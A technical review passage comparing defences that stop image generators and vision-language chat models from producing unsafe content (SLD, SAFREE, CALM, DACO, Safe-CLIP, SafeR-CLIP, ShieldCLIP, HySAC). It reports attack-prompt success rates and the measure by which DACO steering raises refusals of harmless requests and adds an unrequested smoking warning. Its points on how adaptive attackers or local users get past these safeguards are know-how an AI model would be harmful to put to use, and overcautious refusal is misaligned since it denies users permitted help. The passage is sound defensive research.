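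$$\epsilon=\epsilon_0+s\,\big[(\epsilon_p-\epsilon_0)-\mu\,(\epsilon_S-\epsilon_0)\big].$$

Here $s$ is the usual guidance strength. The weight $\mu$ varies across the prediction and is zero wherever $\epsilon_p$ exceeds $\epsilon_S$ by at least a set threshold.

Blocking bad words isn't enough to prevent unsafe images. An automatic tool rated only 1.5% of the prompts in I2P, the paper's benchmark, as toxic, yet Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced inappropriate images 39% of the time across the whole benchmark. The strongest version of SLD lowered this to 9% but raised FID (lower is better) from 14.4 to 18.8. The detectors' false-alarm rate was also about 9%, so few of the images still flagged may really have been inappropriate.

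Those prompts came from ordinary users who weren't trying to defeat a safeguard. In *SAFREE*, Yoon, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested SLD on prompts from existing attack methods, and its strongest version did much worse. It still produced nudity for 57% of the prompts in the Ring-A-Bell collection and 84% of those in MMA-Diffusion.

SAFREE mainly edits the prompt. It leaves out each token in turn, averages the others, and measures how far the average lies from a subspace built from unsafe terms. If leaving out a token gives a distance more than 1% above the average distance for the other tokens, SAFREE treats that token as unsafe. It deletes the token's component in the unsafe subspace, then projects the result onto the span of the prompt's own vectors so that the generator doesn't receive an unfamiliar input.

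The second projection can restore part of what the first removed. Suppose the first coordinate is unsafe and the prompt's vectors all lie on the line through (0.6, 0.8). The first projection moves a token at (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 0.8), and the second moves it to about (0.38, 0.51), which restores 64% of the unsafe component. A real prompt's vectors span more than a line, but the two projections conflict in this way whenever the unsafe directions lie partly outside that span.

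In the original tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4, SAFREE cut the success rate of Ring-A-Bell prompts from 83% to 11% and of MMA-Diffusion prompts from 96% to 59%. Finding the unsafe tokens seems to matter more than projecting them. When Yoon and colleagues replaced those tokens with blanks instead, 51% of the MMA-Diffusion prompts succeeded, fewer than with the full method. On a third set of prompts, 43% succeeded with blanks and 38% with the full method. Blanks also lowered image quality slightly.

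Researchers still build on both methods. *InGuard* uses SAFREE as its main baseline for prompt editing and tests on five newer generators. *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) adds a control algorithm to SLD or SAFREE and reports that this suppresses unsafe content more strongly without reducing quality on harmless prompts.

### Matched pairs instead of a list of harms

CALM, the defence proposed in *Keep It CALM* in October 2026, starts from the finding that no compact subspace covers all kinds of harm. It replaces the list of unsafe terms with pairs of an unsafe term and a harmless partner, such as "physical attack" and "contact sport". A chatbot wrote 30 pairs for each of the seven harm categories, and nobody edited them.

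CALM first decides which categories a prompt touches. Let $x$ be the prompt's pooled embedding, and let $u_i$ and $b_i$ be the embeddings of the unsafe and harmless terms in pair $i$, all rescaled to length 1. The margin

$$m_i=x\cdot u_i-x\cdot b_i$$

is positive if the prompt is closer to the unsafe term. CALM combines the 30 margins of a category into a score that leans towards the largest:

$$s_c=0.1\,\log\Big(\frac1{30}\sum_{i}e^{m_i/0.1}\Big).$$

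It selects up to three categories with positive scores. If there are none, it leaves the prompt alone.

A prompt for a boxing match is presumably closer to "contact sport" than to "physical attack", so the margin for that pair is negative. But the prompt may be closer to "beating" than to that term's partner, "drumming". If that margin were 0.3 and the other 29 were −0.05, the average would be −0.04 but the score would be +0.02, so CALM would treat the prompt as violent. The paper doesn't report how often this happens with harmless prompts.

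Next, CALM edits the token states. For each selected category, it averages the differences $u_i-b_i$ and rescales the result to get a direction $q_c$. For a single pair, the plane through the origin perpendicular to this direction contains exactly the points that are equally similar to both terms. CALM requires each token to be slightly beyond that plane, on the harmless side. If a token $h$ violates this for one category, the smallest edit that fixes it is

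$$h^*=h-\big[q_c\cdot h+0.05\lVert h\rVert\big]_+\,q_c,$$

where $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative values with zero. If a token violates the rule for two or three categories, CALM finds the nearest point that satisfies them all.

This edit moves the tokens it changes at least as far as projection would. If the direction for hitting in the earlier example were $q_c$, a token with a component of 0.6 would move by 0.65, compared with 0.6 under projection. But a token with a component of −0.6 wouldn't move, so the peaceful street would remain peaceful. The boxing match would be preserved only if CALM didn't select the violence category.

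The last correction takes place while the image forms. Write $r=\epsilon_p-\epsilon_0$ for the pull of the edited prompt, and $g_c$ for the difference between the noise predictions for a category's unsafe terms and for their harmless partners, rescaled to length 1. At each location in the image, CALM adds

$$\Delta r=-3\sum_c w_c\,[g_c\cdot r]_+\,g_c,$$

where the weights $w_c$ sum to 1. It does this during the first 30% of the steps, and never lets $\Delta r$ become longer than $r$.

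The factor of 3 makes this correction overshoot. If one category is active and a fifth of $r$'s length lies along $g_c$, the correction turns +0.2 into −0.4, whereas projection would give zero. The weights also differ little between strong and weak evidence. Under the paper's formula, categories with scores of 0.30 and 0.02 receive weights of 57% and 43%.

### Results on attack prompts and newer generators

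Park, Lee and Shim reran the older methods alongside their own on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The comparison includes SGF, a 2026 add-on that uses reference images to guide SLD or SAFREE away from harmful content. The first three columns show the share of attack prompts that produced nudity, according to an automatic detector. The last two show the quality of 10,000 images generated from ordinary COCO captions.

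| | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiffAtk | MMA-Diffusion | FID | CLIP similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 79.7% | 80.2% | 96.2% | 24.5 | 0.312 |
| SLD | 64.6% | 69.0% | 93.6% | 28.9 | 0.306 |
| SLD + SGF | 16.5% | 20.7% | 42.5% | 36.4 | 0.291 |
| SAFREE | 27.8% | 28.4% | 60.3% | 26.4 | 0.308 |
| SAFREE + SGF | 7.6% | 25.9% | 58.1% | 26.9 | 0.300 |
| CALM | 7.6% | 17.6% | 18.2% | 24.7 | 0.309 |

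CALM ties with SAFREE plus SGF on Ring-A-Bell and has its largest lead on MMA-Diffusion, the hardest collection. Its images of ordinary scenes are almost as good as the unprotected generator's. SAFREE's rate on Ring-A-Bell is more than twice the 11% in its original paper, so rates from different papers aren't directly comparable. No independent group has published a comparison that includes CALM.

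Xiang and colleagues' category-selection method, which steers away from only the most relevant category, did worse than CALM in a separate comparison. On Ring-A-Bell, 48% of the prompts succeeded when the method was combined with SLD and 72% with SAFREE. SAFREE alone let 28% succeed, so choosing a single category can remove too little.

The gains on other kinds of harm are smaller. On 379 I2P prompts, a chat model judged an average of 37.8% of cases per category harmful without a safeguard and 15.9% with CALM. With a different judge, CALM did about as well as SLD plus SGF. On a dataset with 20 harm categories, CALM lowered the rate from 32.0% to 11.5%. Safe-CLIP, a retrained encoder, did slightly better at 9.0%, but its training data came from the same dataset. Each method produced only 200 images for this test, so the gap between the two is five images.

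CALM doesn't seem to depend heavily on its particular wordlist. With lists from two other language models, the success rate on MMA-Diffusion was 12.2% and 21.3%. On the other two collections, both lists gave lower success rates than the original. Using only a quarter of the pairs made no clear difference on a sample of 30 prompts.

The ablations used three samples of 30 prompts each:

| | Attack success |
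|---|---|
| Deleting one pooled unsafe subspace | 45.6% |
| CALM without the token edit | 28.9% |
| CALM without the image correction | 10.0% |
| CALM with up to seven categories instead of three | 6.7% |
| Complete CALM | 6.7% |

The token edit clearly helps, which is evidence that directions computed from pooled embeddings can work on the token states a generator uses. The image correction may help too, but the difference between 6.7% and 10.0% is one prompt in 30. Limiting CALM to three categories did not change attack success.

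CALM also works on newer generators, using each generator's own text encoder to embed the same pairs. The table shows attack success on Ring-A-Bell, with CLIP similarity in brackets.

| | No safeguard | SAFREE | CALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 69.6% (0.282) | 30.4% (0.273) | 24.1% (0.275) |
| FLUX.1 | 73.4% (0.311) | 72.2% (0.261) | 43.0% (0.286) |
| SANA1.5 | 39.2% (0.324) | 27.8% (0.278) | 16.5% (0.296) |
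| OmniGen2 | 62.0% (0.268) | 32.9% (0.194) | 19.0% (0.264) |

SAFREE has almost no effect on FLUX.1's unsafe output, and it makes the images fit their prompts less well. CALM reduces unsafe output more, but more than two in five attack prompts still succeed. CALM also lowers CLIP similarity by nearly a tenth on FLUX.1 and SANA1.5, although the paper describes it as close to that of the unprotected generators.

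### Steering a chat model with thousands of concepts

A chat model can also produce harmful text in response to a picture and a question. To prevent this, *DACO*, a 2026 conference paper by Luo, Yang and colleagues, edits the activations inside the language model that writes the answer. The method uses CLIP only to find training examples, so its results provide little evidence about the geometry of CLIP's joint space.

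For each of about 15,000 concepts from WordNet, CLIP retrieves 50 captioned images that match the concept and 50 that don't. The concept's direction is the chat model's average activation on the matching examples minus its average on the non-matching ones. Together, these directions form the concept dictionary. A larger chat model then rates each concept as desirable or undesirable.

Orthogonal projection would work badly with so many overlapping concepts. Suppose an activation is $2a+b$, where $a$ stands for medicine and $b$ for poison, both have length 1, and their inner product is 0.6. The activation extends 2.2 units along $b$, because $a$ points partly towards $b$. Projection subtracts all 2.2 units and leaves $2a-1.2b$, whose cosine with $a$ is only 0.8. A method that could recover the original coefficients would subtract only one unit of $b$ and leave the medicine component, $2a$,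 intact.

DACO estimates such coefficients with a sparse autoencoder. Training starts from the concept dictionary, so the learned directions are easier to interpret. While the model generates the first 50 tokens of its answer, DACO subtracts the contributions of undesirable directions at five layers and adds a fixed amount of the desirable ones.

The table compares DACO with adding ten desirable concept vectors and subtracting ten undesirable ones. Safety is an automatic judge's average score for answers on JailBreakV-28K, a benchmark of attacks on chat models. The judge gave controversial answers half a point. MMMU consists of multiple-choice questions about images.

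| | Safety: no steering | Safety: fixed vectors | Safety: DACO | MMMU: no steering | MMMU: fixed vectors | MMMU: DACO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 54.3% | 67.5% | 84.1% | 54.6% | 44.1% | 52.1% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 20.3% | 55.9% | 80.3% | 34.6% | 29.2% | 33.1% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 64.9% | 84.7% | 97.0% | 66.3% | 53.2% | 62.0% |

DACO makes all three models safer than the fixed vectors do and reduces accuracy much less. It adds about 15% to the time per token. When Luo and colleagues built the dictionary from captions alone, the Qwen model's safety score from a second judge fell from 90.3% to 84.8%, and its MMMU accuracy from 52.1% to 49.0%. Directions estimated from text therefore carry over only partly to inputs with images, even inside a chat model.

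DACO still relies on something like a single unsafe direction when it decides what to remove. It averages the most undesirable concept vectors and labels a learned direction as undesirable if its cosine distance from that average is at most 0.11. With the usual definition of cosine distance, every direction it removes lies within about 27 degrees of the average. It would miss a kind of harm whose direction lies outside that range, however many concepts the dictionary contains. The paper mentions the option of using several averages, but DACO uses one to save computation.

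### What the methods assume, and what remains untested

All four methods add or subtract vectors, but they need different kinds of linearity.

| | Linear assumption | Access needed | Evidence on safety-adjacent content |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLD | One list of harms gives a useful direction at each step of generation | Noise predictions | General image quality only |
| SAFREE | One subspace contains the unsafe part of any prompt | Token states and image features | General image quality only |
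| CALM | The shift from unsafe to harmless is similar within a category | Token states and noise predictions | Preserved embeddings and example images |
| DACO | An activation is a sum of a few concept directions | Activations at five layers, plus training an autoencoder | Refusals of harmless requests |

CALM's assumption is the hardest to judge. The shifts from "hostage" to "guest" and from "beating" to "drumming" belong to the same category, but they may have little in common. If all 30 shifts in a category were equally long and at right angles to each other, their average direction would have a cosine of only 0.18 with each. The token edit works better than that would suggest, perhaps because the shifts do share a component. But changing the token states in any direction might also disrupt some attack prompts. In the study that transferred safety directions between models, a random direction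 nearly halved harmful output on one generator, and *Keep It CALM* does not include a random-direction control.

DACO's paper has the most direct measurement of how steering affects harmless requests that contain alarming cues. The Qwen model refused 9% of these requests without steering, 11% with DACO and 18% with fixed vectors. Refusal rates don't capture subtler changes. In one example from the paper, a user asks for a travel brochure about a family beach, using a picture that includes cigarettes. The answer with DACO gives a smoking warning before the brochure.

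CALM's matched pairs and category selection preserve harmless embeddings better than deleting a pooled subspace of the same size. The paper shows example images for safety-adjacent prompts, but it doesn't measure how often a request for surgery or a boxing match produces the wrong image. We can't infer this from good scores on COCO captions, because few of those captions are close to unsafe content.

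Editing the prompt also has limits when harm appears only in the image. *Test-Time Scaling for Safe Text-Guided Image Generation via Intermediate Clean Estimates* (2026) therefore monitors estimates of the finished image during generation and intervenes if prohibited content starts to appear. *InGuard* combines prompt editing with a classifier on the prompt's embedding and a detector that checks the partly generated image.

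All of these edits require control over the running model. A company that hosts a generator can enforce them, but someone who runs an open model on their own computer can switch them off.

The main tests of SLD, SAFREE, CALM and DACO all use existing prompts or benchmarks, not attackers who adapted to the defence. *PromptSafe* (2025) trains a safety embedding for image generators. Adaptive attackers who knew its details and could interfere with that training clearly weakened it, though it held up better against jailbreak prompts. Park, Lee and Shim acknowledge that attackers with full access to CALM's pairs or thresholds remain a harder problem, and recommend using CALM as one of several layers of protection.

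## Can CLIP be retrained so that unsafe inputs land somewhere safe?

Run-time edits such as CALM leave the encoder unchanged and correct its output each time it runs. The alternative is to retrain the encoder once so that it gives a violent caption roughly the same embedding as a peaceful one. Image search tools, image generators and chat models built on CLIP could then use the new encoder without other changes. Retraining requires examples of unsafe inputs and the embeddings they should get, but it doesn't require a single direction that covers every kind of harm.

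### Learning from matched pairs

*Safe-CLIP* (Poppi, Poppi and colleagues, 2023) retrained both of CLIP's encoders in this way. It took the additive structure that Trager and colleagues found as a hint that a distinct path leads from safe to unsafe regions. The encoders learned this path from examples, and the paper didn't compute it directly.

The examples come from ViSU, a dataset of 165,000 groups, each containing a photograph and caption from COCO, an unsafe caption and an unsafe image. A language model wrote the unsafe caption by adding one of twenty kinds of harm to the original, and an image generator generated the unsafe image from that caption. GPT-3.5 classified 79% of the rewritten captions as unsafe, so perhaps a fifth are harmless.

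Let $u$ and $v$ be the original embeddings of the safe caption and image, and let a star mark the unsafe versions. A hat marks the embeddings from the encoders in training. Part of the loss for one group is, up to weights,

$$-\hat u^*\cdot u-\hat v^*\cdot v-\hat u\cdot u-\hat v\cdot v.$$

The first two terms pull the embeddings of the unsafe caption and image towards those of their safe counterparts, and the last two keep the embeddings of safe inputs where they were. The rest of the loss is contrastive, like CLIP's own, and trains the model to match the unsafe caption to the safe photograph among all the photographs in the batch, and the unsafe image to the safe caption.

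Poppi and colleagues tested the retrained model by using unsafe captions to search a mixture of safe and unsafe images. The matching safe photograph came first for 8.0% of the captions, compared with 2.0% for the original CLIP. When they used unsafe images to search for safe captions, the rate rose from 4.5% to 19.1%. The retrained model also matched safe photographs to their own captions more often than the original did (45.3% against 39.8%). But the test photographs come from COCO, like the training data, and a version trained only on the safe pairs reached 48.1%.

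With the new text encoder, Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced unsafe images for 3.6% of ViSU's unsafe captions instead of 26.2%. On the I2P prompts, which real users wrote, the rate fell only from 35.7% to 22.2%. The smaller drop is probably mostly because the encoder was trained on captions written in the same way as ViSU's test captions. In LLaVA, an open chat model, the new image encoder reduced the share of descriptions that GPT-3.5 judged unsafe from 62.6% to 26.7% for one set of real nude images.

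### The cost in ordinary accuracy

*SafeR-CLIP* (Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues, 2025) measured how the retraining affected tasks unrelated to safety. Average zero-shot accuracy across 11 image-classification datasets fell from 74.3% to 52.2%, a drop of 22 percentage points that later papers cite as "22%". On a dataset of flower species, accuracy fell from 77.7% to 43.6%.

A version of CLIP trained only on ViSU's safe pairs scored 67.3%, so seven of the 22 points lost came from narrowing the model to COCO-style data. The other 15 were lost when training also redirected unsafe inputs.

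Yousaf and colleagues blame the choice of safe targets. In ViSU, the caption "A deadly looking gun on a table next to a child" is paired with one about a bundt cake on a table next to fruit, and a caption about a robbery at a grocery store is paired with one about a snowboarder. To learn these pairs, the model has to move embeddings a long way for reasons unrelated to safety.

The contrastive part of the loss makes this worse, because it treats every other safe caption in the batch as wrong. Suppose the picture of the gun and child has a cosine of 0.20 with the cake caption and 0.24 with "A kid sitting at a table with some food". At CLIP's lowest temperature, the second caption gets about 55 times the probability of the first. Training then pushes the picture strongly away from the better description because that caption belongs to another group.

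### A nearer target

SafeR-CLIP replaces that contrastive term with a comparison between just two captions. For an unsafe image, it is

$$\log\left(1+e^{\hat v^*\cdot u^*-\hat v^*\cdot u}\right),$$

with a mirrored version for unsafe captions. The only wrong answer is now the image's own unsafe caption, so other safe captions no longer count against it.

This loss pushes the image embedding along $u-u^*$, the safe caption minus the unsafe one. Well-matched captions differ mostly in the harm, as in the matched pairs used for steering generators. With the cake caption, the push also removes the child and adds the cake. The loss has no temperature, so it pushes with nearly constant strength, even after the image embedding is closer to the safe caption than to the unsafe one.

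The second change is to pick better pairs. Before training, SafeR-CLIP searches all the safe captions once to find the one with the highest cosine similarity to each unsafe caption, as measured by the original text encoder. It uses that safe caption and its photograph as the target. Averaging the nearest two or three captions instead made redirection less accurate.

The third change is to the order of the training pairs. The first epoch uses only easy pairs, whose captions are already similar. The second adds medium pairs, and the remaining seven use all pairs.

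The table gives results for both of the paper's safety tests. A redirection counts as successful if an unsafe query retrieves its safe counterpart first. Yousaf and colleagues retrained Safe-CLIP themselves, so its scores differ from those in the original paper.

| | Zero-shot accuracy | Unsafe caption to safe image, ViSU | Unsafe caption to safe image, NSFWCaps | Unsafe image to safe caption, ViSU | Unsafe image to safe caption, NSFWCaps |
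|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 74.3% | 2.8% | 3.8% | 5.5% | 7.9% |
| CLIP, safe pairs only | 67.3% | 2.0% | 4.6% | 6.6% | 13.1% |
| Safe-CLIP | 52.2% | 14.5% | 35.4% | 23.8% | 47.1% |
| SafeR-CLIP | 60.2% | 27.9% | 79.5% | 24.6% | 72.3% |

SafeR-CLIP recovers 8.0 points of the accuracy lost to redirection, but it is still 14 points below the original CLIP. The new loss accounts for 4.2 points of the gain, the nearest captions for 2.2 and the training order for 1.6. These figures all come from a single random seed, so the smaller gains could partly be chance.

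Yousaf and colleagues built NSFWCaps, a test set of 1,000 groups, because ViSU's pairs match so poorly. A typical unsafe caption in NSFWCaps adds a handgun to an otherwise unchanged description of a vase of flowers on a table. On this set, unsafe captions retrieve the right safe image almost as often as safe captions do (79.5% against 81.8%). The set also suits the method, since the safe counterpart of a minimally edited caption is usually its nearest safe caption too. On ViSU, a model that retrieved a reasonable safe image would often be marked wrong, because the expected match can be as unrelated as a snowboarder for a robbery.

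In image generation, SafeR-CLIP is no safer than Safe-CLIP. On I2P, they produce unsafe images at rates of 16.0% and 16.1%, compared with 37.1% for the original encoder. SafeR-CLIP's method also works on SigLIP, where it lowered zero-shot accuracy from 83.8% to 76.6%, while Safe-CLIP's method lowered it to 71.3%. With the retrained SigLIP, the chat model LLaVA-OneVision gave unsafe descriptions of nude images 9.4% of the time instead of 19.6%, and lost one to four points on three general benchmarks.

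### Generated doesn't mean unsafe

A harmless input shouldn't be redirected, even to a better target. *ShieldCLIP*, a successor to Safe-CLIP from the same group, therefore labels each generated caption and image separately as safe or unsafe. In its new dataset, ViSUv2, 39% of the generated pairs have one safe half and one unsafe half, and in another 9% both halves are safe. For example, a caption about fraud can produce a picture of an ordinary office, and a harmless caption about an operating room can produce disturbing surgical images. Safe-CLIP would redirect both halves of all these pairs, while ShieldCLIP redirects the unsafe halves and keeps the safe ones in place.

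On I2P, ShieldCLIP lowered the rate of harmful images from 38.1% to 3.5%, compared with 21.8% for Safe-CLIP and 16.8% for SafeR-CLIP. Both the new data and the new loss contributed. Safe-CLIP's loss with the new data gave 8.1%, and ShieldCLIP's loss with the old images and captions gave 7.4%. The automatic detectors used to measure these rates had also labelled the training images, but a separate detector, LlavaGuard, ranked the three encoders in the same order.

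ShieldCLIP still trades quality for safety. Moving from the setting that favours preservation most to the one that favours it least reduced the rate of harmful images on ViSUv2 from 3.3% to 0.7%, but it also raised FID from 15.1 to 19.6 and lowered CLIP similarity from 0.258 to 0.241.

The paper also retested the older encoders, and its results for SafeR-CLIP conflict with those in the original paper. Both papers mixed real nude images, or unsafe captions, with safe material from the web and counted how often an unsafe query returned an unsafe item.

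| | Caption as query: Yousaf and colleagues | Caption as query: *ShieldCLIP* | Image as query: Yousaf and colleagues | Image as query: *ShieldCLIP* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 99.6% | 57.1% | 94.1% | 65.6% |
| Safe-CLIP | 43.1% | 8.2% | 13.0% | 28.8% |
| SafeR-CLIP | 27.0% | 0.0% | 10.7% | 70.3% |

The figures for the original CLIP differ by up to 42 points, so the set-ups can't be equivalent. The papers also disagree about how SafeR-CLIP ranks. In one, it is the safest of the three when the query is an image, and in the other it is worse than no retraining. Both teams were testing a rival's method against their own, so an independent test would be more useful than either.

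One of ShieldCLIP's ablations shows how such a lopsided result can arise. With only the cosine terms in the loss, unsafe captions never retrieved a harmful image, but unsafe images always retrieved a harmful caption, and FID rose to 80.3. Moving all unsafe captions closer to images and all unsafe images away from captions would have this effect without the model learning anything about harm. A safety test that covers only one retrieval direction can therefore be badly misleading.

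### Harm as distance from the centre

HySAC takes the opposite approach and makes unsafe content easier to recognise. In *Hyperbolic Safety-Aware Vision-Language Models*, Poppi, Kasarla and colleagues (2025) retrained CLIP on ViSU so that an embedding's distance from a central point shows how unsafe it is. They used hyperbolic space, where room grows much faster with distance than in flat space. A circle of radius 5 has a circumference of about 31 on a flat plane and about 466 on a hyperbolic plane with curvature −1. This makes hyperbolic space well suited to representing trees, in which each general concept branches into many specific ones.

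HySAC represents a point by its ordinary coordinates $p$ and one extra number, $p_0=\sqrt{1/\kappa+\lVert p\rVert^2}$, where $-\kappa$ is the curvature. The distance between two points is

$$d(p,q)=\frac{1}{\sqrt\kappa}\cosh^{-1}\big(\kappa\,(p_0q_0-p\cdot q)\big).$$

Each point also has an entailment cone, which opens away from the centre and should contain the more specific versions of that point's concept. The angle between the cone's axis and its side is

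$$\omega(p)=\sin^{-1}\frac{0.2}{\sqrt\kappa\,\lVert p\rVert}.$$

With $\kappa=1$, this angle is 30 degrees at $\lVert p\rVert=0.4$ but only about 6 degrees at $\lVert p\rVert=2$, so general concepts, which lie near the centre, have wider cones than specific ones. Training penalises any point too far outside the cone it belongs in.

The cones form a chain in which a safe caption's cone should contain its photograph, the photograph's cone the unsafe caption, and the unsafe caption's cone the unsafe image. This treats harm as a detail added to a safe scene, which fits a vase next to a handgun, since that is a special case of a vase. ViSU's poor matches are a problem here too, because a robbery, for example, isn't a special case of snowboarding.

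HySAC redirects an unsafe query by moving it straight towards the centre until it reaches a distance typical of safe content. The query keeps its direction from the centre, which should preserve its subject. The model therefore has a single axis for harm, which ordinary CLIP seems to lack, but this axis is distance from the centre rather than a direction. An operator can also move a query outwards to find unsafe content on purpose.

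After redirection, HySAC ranked the matching safe photograph first for 30.5% of unsafe captions and the matching safe caption first for 42.1% of unsafe images, compared with 8.0% and 19.1% for the published Safe-CLIP. When the aim was to find the matching *unsafe* image, it succeeded for 81.1% of captions, against 68.4% for the original CLIP. ShieldCLIP's paper reports a less favourable result, with HySAC returning a harmful caption for 74.9% of ViSU's unsafe images. That figure and the 42.1% that retrieved safe captions add up to more than 100%, so the two papers must have used different settings.

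The distance also works as a classifier, with the threshold set at the average distance for ViSU. It caught 99.5% of the images in a set that contained only nudity, but a set with no safe images can't measure false alarms. On 442 mixed images, half of them safe, it missed 6.8% of the unsafe images and flagged 16.5% of the safe ones. An existing classifier built on CLIP missed 11.0% of the unsafe images and flagged 0.1% of the safe ones.

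Poppi, Kasarla and colleagues report 78.9% accuracy for HySAC and 76.9% for the older classifier, but these figures don't fit the error rates. On a balanced set, the error rates imply about 88% for HySAC and 94% for the older classifier. If the error rates are right, HySAC is better only for someone who minds missed unsafe images far more than false alarms.

### Does it fit existing systems?

Yousaf and colleagues object that hyperbolic encoders are currently incompatible with downstream applications. Stable Diffusion and LLaVA were trained on the original CLIP's representations, and HySAC reorganises its space around distances that those systems were not trained to use. *ShieldCLIP* likewise compares HySAC with the other encoders only in retrieval, not in generation.

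*Harnessing Hyperbolic Geometry for Harmful Prompt Detection and Sanitization* (Maljkovic, Briglia and colleagues, 2026) partly gets around the problem by using HySAC's text encoder as a filter in front of a generator. The detector learns a radius $R$ that encloses most harmless prompts, and flags any prompt further from the centre. A second module identifies the words that triggered the flag and replaces them, for example "naked" with "clothed". The generator then receives the cleaned prompt, so it doesn't have to process a hyperbolic embedding. Maljkovic and colleagues report that detection remained strong against several attacks, including one designed specifically to defeat the detector by an attacker with full access to it.

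This answers the objection for prompt filtering, but not for a chat model that needs a safer image encoder as a built-in part.

### Erasing, redirecting and separating

Erasing harm would mean giving an unsafe input and its harmless version the same embedding. Redirection aims for this and also chooses where that embedding should be, so perfect redirection would also erase harm. HySAC keeps the two versions apart and lets whoever runs the system decide what to do with unsafe inputs.

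Redirection needs no decision at run time, but it can make a model produce false descriptions. *ShieldCLIP* includes a photograph of a sink full of red liquid. With the original encoder, LLaVA described the liquid as looking like blood and mentioned a possible injury. With ShieldCLIP's encoder, it described a sink of water with a spoon floating in it. The second description is harmless to read, but it would be useless to a moderator and dangerous for a blind person asking what was in the sink.

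Separation avoids this and lets moderators search for harmful material. It also gives an attacker who can set the distance a better tool than the original CLIP for finding such material.

Unsafe Weights Manipulation, which D'Incà and colleagues proposed in 2025, is meant to suppress unsafe features without retraining by changing, when the model runs, the weights that carry them. Yousaf and colleagues, who have a competing method, call it efficient but say that it improves safety only a little and doesn't generalise across tasks. Gentile and colleagues' edit to CLIP's attention heads also barely changed how often unsafe queries returned safe results.

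### Can the unsafe information still be recovered?

A retrained encoder can behave safely and still contain the information that retraining was meant to remove. Suppose unsafe captions used to score about 0.30 on some harm direction and their safe counterparts about 0.10. After retraining, the unsafe ones score 0.12 and the safe ones still score 0.10. A filter with the old threshold of 0.20 now passes everything, and a generator may treat the unsafe captions as harmless. But if each caption's score is within less than 0.01 of its group's score, a new threshold of 0.11 still separates the two groups perfectly.

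HySAC's experiments offer some indirect evidence about Safe-CLIP. Given unsafe captions as queries over a mix of safe and unsafe images, Safe-CLIP ranked the matching unsafe image first for 47.7% of captions and the matching safe image first for only 8.0%. If redirection had fully worked, the unsafe image should have had no such advantage. However, the advantage does not have to come from the image's harmful content. In ViSU, the unsafe image illustrates the unsafe caption, while the safe photograph may show a different scene, so the scene alone could explain why Safe-CLIP ranked the unsafe image higher.

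Prompts from existing attacks are another indirect test. In *ShieldCLIP*'s comparison, Ring-A-Bell prompts produced harmful images 62.5% of the time with the original encoder, 21.3% with Safe-CLIP, 25.0% with SafeR-CLIP and never with ShieldCLIP, although the LlavaGuard classifier put ShieldCLIP's rate at 1.3%. But the attack prompts predate the retrained encoders, and a prompt tuned to one encoder can fail on another just because the weights have changed. An attacker who tunes prompts to the new encoder might do better.

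Training a new classifier on the retrained embeddings would test this more directly. The test would need closely matched pairs, such as those in NSFWCaps, so that the classifier couldn't rely on scenery, and separate results for each kind of harm. If the classifier could still tell the vase from the vase with a handgun, the embeddings would still encode the difference, and later training on top of the encoder could use it again.
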